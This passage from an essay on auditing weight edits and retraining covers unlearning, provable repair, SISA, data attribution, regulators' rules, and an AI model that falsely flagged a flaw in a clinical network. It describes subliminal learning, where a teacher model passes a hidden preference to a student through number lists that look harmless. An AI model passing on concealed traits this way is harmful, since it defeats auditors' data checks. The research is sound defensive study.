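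Earlier work had tried to recover deliberately removed facts. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from language models, then tried to recover them by searching the intermediate layers and by asking reworded questions. They recovered up to 38% of the deleted answers, counting an attempt as successful if the answer was among a small number of candidates. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. Models that seemed to retain 21% of the targeted knowledge retained 83% after the researchers stored each weight in only four bits, a common way to save memory. This coarse rounding apparently erased much of the small change to the weights that had suppressed the knowledge.

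How much it matters that the old fact can be recovered depends on the purpose of the edit. If the firm has moved from Leeds to Oslo, leaving "Leeds" recoverable does little harm and makes the edit easier to undo. If a court has ordered the removal of somebody's home address, the edit has failed if the address can still be recovered. The log should state whether the editor meant to replace a fact or delete it. For a deletion, the auditor should try to recover the fact by rewording the question, supplying the first token of the answer, rounding the weights and briefly retraining the model. If all of these fail, that is useful evidence that the fact is gone, but another method might still recover it.

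### Repairs with a proof

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Provable repair instead calculates a change to the weights that comes with a guarantee for every input in a stated set X:

minimise ‖Δ‖ so that the network with weights W + Δ meets the requirement for every x in X

The set may be infinite. Suppose the unit with weights (1, 1) must give at least 2 for every input on the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Its output changes steadily along the line, so it is enough to check the two ends, which require

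w₁ ≥ 2 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2

The smallest change raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ unchanged. With this change, the requirement provably holds for every input on the line. The proof doesn't cover other inputs, such as (2, 0), whose output rises from 2 to 4. An editor who wants to protect that output has to add a condition for it, and the solver may then find that no change meets all the conditions.

Networks with several layers are harder because their units switch on and off as the input changes. In 2021, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur separated the part of the network that decides which units are on from the part that calculates the output. If the editor changes a single layer, and only in the second part, the output depends linearly on the new weights. A standard solver can then find the smallest repair or prove that no change to that layer would work.

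This works best where someone can write down exactly what the network should do. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) studied such a case, although they didn't use provable repair. They trained networks with 433 to 4,801 weights to decide which radiotherapy requests need a specialist's attention, and planted flaws in some of the networks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the medical rules and the weights, but no data and no way to run the network. In the main test, it identified 16 of 18 flaws and repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights. Fine-tuning could also repair the networks, but it changed nearly every weight.

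A specialist can read a change to three weights, which helps an audit, but the experiment shows why somebody has to check the change. Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. In another it reported a flaw that didn't exist, and its edit spoiled 2,018 correct decisions out of about 420,000. Some successful repairs used such large weights that they failed when the network ran with 16-bit numbers. Most of the affected networks then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a specialist. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic wouldn't rule out this failure. Running the networks on test cases and comparing their decisions with the rules found every flaw in under a second.

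Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal methods to do better than a language model on networks this small, because a verifier could prove that a network follows the rules or return a case where it doesn't. But they note that these methods need an exact specification and that the computation they require grows quickly with the size of the network.

Open-ended language lacks such a specification. In the clinical task, X is a range of doses and volumes, and the requirement is a yes-or-no decision. For Hale Textiles, X would have to contain every text in which the firm's location matters, including invoices and stories that never mention a headquarters. Nobody can list these texts or describe them with inequalities. Using a small region around the hidden state for one question as X doesn't solve this, because a rewording may fall outside the region and a question about a different fact may fall inside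 it. The requirement is just as hard to state, since a correct reply can take too many forms to list.

An editor can still get guarantees for narrower claims. She could require "Oslo" to score higher than "Leeds" as the next token after each of 1,000 listed prompts. AlphaEdit's protected keys and the unread slots of a memory layer offer similar guarantees about inputs that somebody has listed or processed in advance. An auditor can verify these guarantees, but the model's belief about the firm also depends on its answers to prompts that aren't on any list.

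## Would retraining with good records be easier to audit?

Nobody can prove much about an edited language model, so an auditor might prefer a model that nobody edits. The developer would freeze each model after testing it, keep a record of everything it learned from, and correct mistakes by training a new version. Even if retraining changes beliefs nobody listed, as the argument for local edits claims, an auditor with good enough records might not need a list.

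### The case for a frozen model

Developers already work roughly like this. They release a model under a version name, usually with a document describing its training and test results, and don't change its weights until they replace it. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in an interview IBM published that modern AI relies on static weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He warned that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

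A test result is valid only for the exact set of weights that was tested. If those weights stay frozen, an auditor can use a checksum (a short code computed from a file) to confirm that a hospital is running the version that passed. But each local edit creates an untested model, and after 1,000 edits there are 499,500 pairs of edits that might interfere with each other.

Testers don't have to examine each pair, though. They can run the same full tests on an edited model as on a retrained one, and a developer could release a quarter's edits together as a new version. So a frozen model is easier to answer for mainly because it changes rarely, which depends on the release schedule. But infrequent releases leave errors in use for longer, and a hospital can't wait until next quarter to correct a dose that is ten times too high.

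If a developer corrects the documents and trains a new model on them from scratch, the model's weights never contain the old answer, so it can't resurface as it can after an edit. The new model can also learn the consequences of the correction, provided the documents mention them. But somebody has to find every old article that puts the firm in Leeds and pay for the training.

Full tests can also miss a fault in a new version. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good in tests before release, but it made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which it could do quickly because it still had the old weights. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial. Restoring the previous version removed all of them, including any that had done no harm.

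### What a training record can show

If the hospital's supplier has kept its 10,000 training documents, an auditor can search them for the drug's name, find the dose misprinted as 400 mg instead of 40 mg, and see who published it. The documents are better evidence of where the error came from than a source an editor writes in a log, because the model learned from them.

Some developers of open models publish such records in full. The training data of OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Most commercial developers keep their data private, so an outside auditor would need special access.

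The auditor also needs evidence that the listed documents really produced the weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that the weights can't prove this. Training uses random batches and parallel hardware, so the same data can produce different weights. It's also possible to get the same weights from different data. She therefore has to check the procedure by observing the training run or repeating it, though a repeat may match only approximately.

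### Retraining only one part

Once the auditor has found the bad document, the supplier can remove it and train again. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to do this with less computation.

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. She trains one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
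3. Within each shard she adds the data one slice at a time, and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, the system combines the answers of all the models, for instance by majority vote.

Suppose a million examples are split into 20 equal shards, with a separate model trained on each. To delete one example, the developer retrains one model on the 49,999 others in its shard and leaves the other 19 models alone. This takes one twentieth of the work of retraining on everything. Dividing each shard into slices saves more work, because the developer can restart from the weights saved just before the deleted example's slice.

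The saving shrinks when several deletions arrive together, since they probably fall in different shards. If k deletions fall at random, the average number of shards affected is

20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

The table compares this with the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues measured using 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Deletions | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full retraining, without slices | Measured speed-up, with slices |
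|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | – |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% | 4.63 times (shopping records) |
| 18 | 12.1 | 60% | 2.45 times (images of house numbers) |
| 39 | 17.3 | 86% | 1.36 times (ImageNet photographs) |

Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make it less accurate. Accuracy fell by under two percentage points for the shopping records and house numbers but by 19.45 points for ImageNet. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop on complex tasks to about two points. However, the scheme doesn't cover that earlier data, and deleting any of it would affect every shard.

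SISA makes retraining itself local, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, describes SISA's purpose the same way. After a deletion, an auditor can confirm that 19 of the 20 models are identical to the old ones. If the models decide by majority vote, she also gets a guarantee about behaviour. One model changing its vote reduces the winning label's lead over any other by at most two votes, so a result of 13 to 7 can become 12 to 8 but can't be reversed. Before the deletion, she can record the votes on any collection of inputs and list the inputs whose answers can't change.

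These results are for classifiers. A language model built this way would have to run 20 networks, each trained on a twentieth of the text, for every token. FlexOlmo's removable experts are a more practical version of the idea.

SISA also removes documents rather than correcting facts, so it suits a misprint that appears in one document. If 300 documents scattered at random across the shards say that Hale Textiles is in Leeds, practically every shard contains some of them, so the developer has to retrain all 20 models and saves no computation.

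### Finding the documents behind an answer

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular drug can't search for its name. She would have to start from a wrong answer and trace it back to the documents behind it. Data attribution can help her do this by estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed. Measuring that change exactly requires retraining the model without the example, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes, so researchers have developed approximations.

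The best-known approximation is the influence function. For a training example z and an answer q, it calculates

influence = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the example z and the answer q. H measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. A high score means that training on z should have made q more probable.

A model with a single weight shows what the approximation can get right and wrong. Let the weight be the model's estimate of the maximum dose, and train it with half the squared error on four documents that say 40, 40, 40 and 400 mg. It settles on the average, 130. Here H is 4, so the predicted effect of removing the misprint is

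(130 − 400) / 4 = −67.5

which would bring the estimate down to 62.5. Retraining without the misprint actually gives 40. The method blames the right document, since removing any of the others would raise the estimate, but it understates the effect by a quarter. With thousands of documents this error almost disappears. In a large network, however, H is far too big to compute exactly, which introduces other errors.

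*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), a document may also score highly because it shares an unrelated feature with the question. For example, a drug leaflet might be blamed for a wrong dose because its phrasing is similar to the question's. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports their claim. The auditor should therefore choose the method herself, before anyone has seen the results.

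Influence functions take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, looking for passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It alphabetically sorts the text that follows every position in the data, so a single search can find the longest match for any passage. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each, taking about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. When an OLMo model's answer included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open web pages from the training data containing those words.

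Liu and colleagues caution against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from documents that worded it differently. OLMoTrace would also miss the misprint if the document said "max. dose 400 mg" and the model wrote "no more than 400 milligrams a day". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same weakness in code. Renaming the variables broke up the matches, so OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages of more than 15 tokens.

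### Traits that the data don't show

All these methods work only if a harmful document looks harmful once somebody finds it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and other researchers reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before. An auditor with a complete record of the student's training data would have seen only numbers.

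In the original experiments, this happened when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason. If the two start from the same weights, under certain conditions a training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Later studies disagree about the conditions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model did so in 8.9%, so an auditor who tested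 only without the system prompt would have seen little difference between the two models.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find subliminal learning when they fine-tuned all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was much weaker. They counted the training runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured the typical increase in those runs.

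| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training that also made the student worse at language. The experiments are good evidence that transfer can happen without a shared starting point, but only weak evidence that the risk between unrelated models is large. Transfer between models that share a starting point is more worrying, because developers often train a model on text written by a closely related model.

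Part of the signal may be simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference, though OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%. Even so, nobody would recognise a preference for dogs from a table of number frequencies. Knowing which model wrote the numbers and how that model was trained would be more useful, so a data record should include both.

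Data attribution can sometimes identify the data responsible for an effect even if no one understands how the data produces it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked the training tokens of a Qwen model by influence. For a preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens were enough to reproduce the whole effect. The ranking was less useful for a preference for elephants, and ranking whole examples for an OLMo model mostly failed. Comparing the teacher model with teachers trained to prefer other animals generally worked better on individual tokens, but an auditor is unlikely to have those other teachers.

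Local edits avoid the problem of hidden traits only if they don't rely on text written by a model. A ROME edit needs little more than a prompt and a new answer. The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used to insert beliefs could in principle carry traits that somebody would miss even after reading all 40,000 documents.

### What regulators require when a model changes

Regulators have to decide which changes need a new review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes generally require another submission.

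Because AI software changes often, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

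The guidance calls for traceability between each planned change and the procedure for making it, which is close to what an audit log needs. In an earlier version, the FDA divided that procedure into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, with no separate heading for direct edits to weights. A manufacturer could presumably describe such edits in its plan, but an edit outside the plan would probably need a new submission, however few weights it changed. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that manufacturers must also state in their plans whether changes are "global" or "local". Here, a local change is one made for a particular hospital or group of patients.

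Few manufacturers have tried this route. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports on a study of devices from 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI devices had no such plan.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, although its rules for those systems don't yet apply. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count.

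The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025. A company that modifies somebody else's model can take on a provider's duties for the modification. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

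Neither the FDA nor the EU has a special category for local edits. A ROME edit takes a few dozen passes through the model, so even thousands of edits would stay far below the Commission's threshold of a third of the original training computation. A company could therefore change what a model says about thousands of drugs without reaching the threshold, which makes computation a poor guide to how much a model's beliefs have changed.

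### Comparing the two routes

The table compares retraining with local edits to an existing network, assuming that the developer keeps good records in both cases.

| Criterion | Retraining with a full data record | Local edits with a full log |
|---|---|---|
| Target success | Good if enough documents state the new fact | Good on direct questions, often worse when the model answers freely |
| Generalisation | Good if the documents use varied wording | Uneven, and some rewordings get the old answer |
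| Behavioural locality | No boundary in advance, except in designs such as SISA | Guaranteed only for inputs that somebody has listed or processed |
| Propagation | Possible if the documents include the consequences | Usually poor unless the editor supplies the consequences |
| Rollback | Exact, but withdraws every change since the saved version | Exact for edits stored separately, difficult for edits that overlap |
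| Log agreement | Lists what the model read, but not which document caused an answer | Accounts for every changed weight, but not for every changed answer |
| Speed of correction | Slow for large models | Usually fast |

Retraining is better when a change has many consequences or when the old fact has to disappear completely. Local edits are better for an isolated error that needs correcting quickly, such as the dose. After either one, someone has to question the model to find out what it now believes, and the same questions can be used for both.

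A developer can also use one method to check the other. The hospital's supplier could correct the dose today with an edit, remove the misprinted document, and train the next version without the edit. If the new version still outputs 400 mg, the error is probably in another document too, and the supplier should look for that document before adding the edit again.
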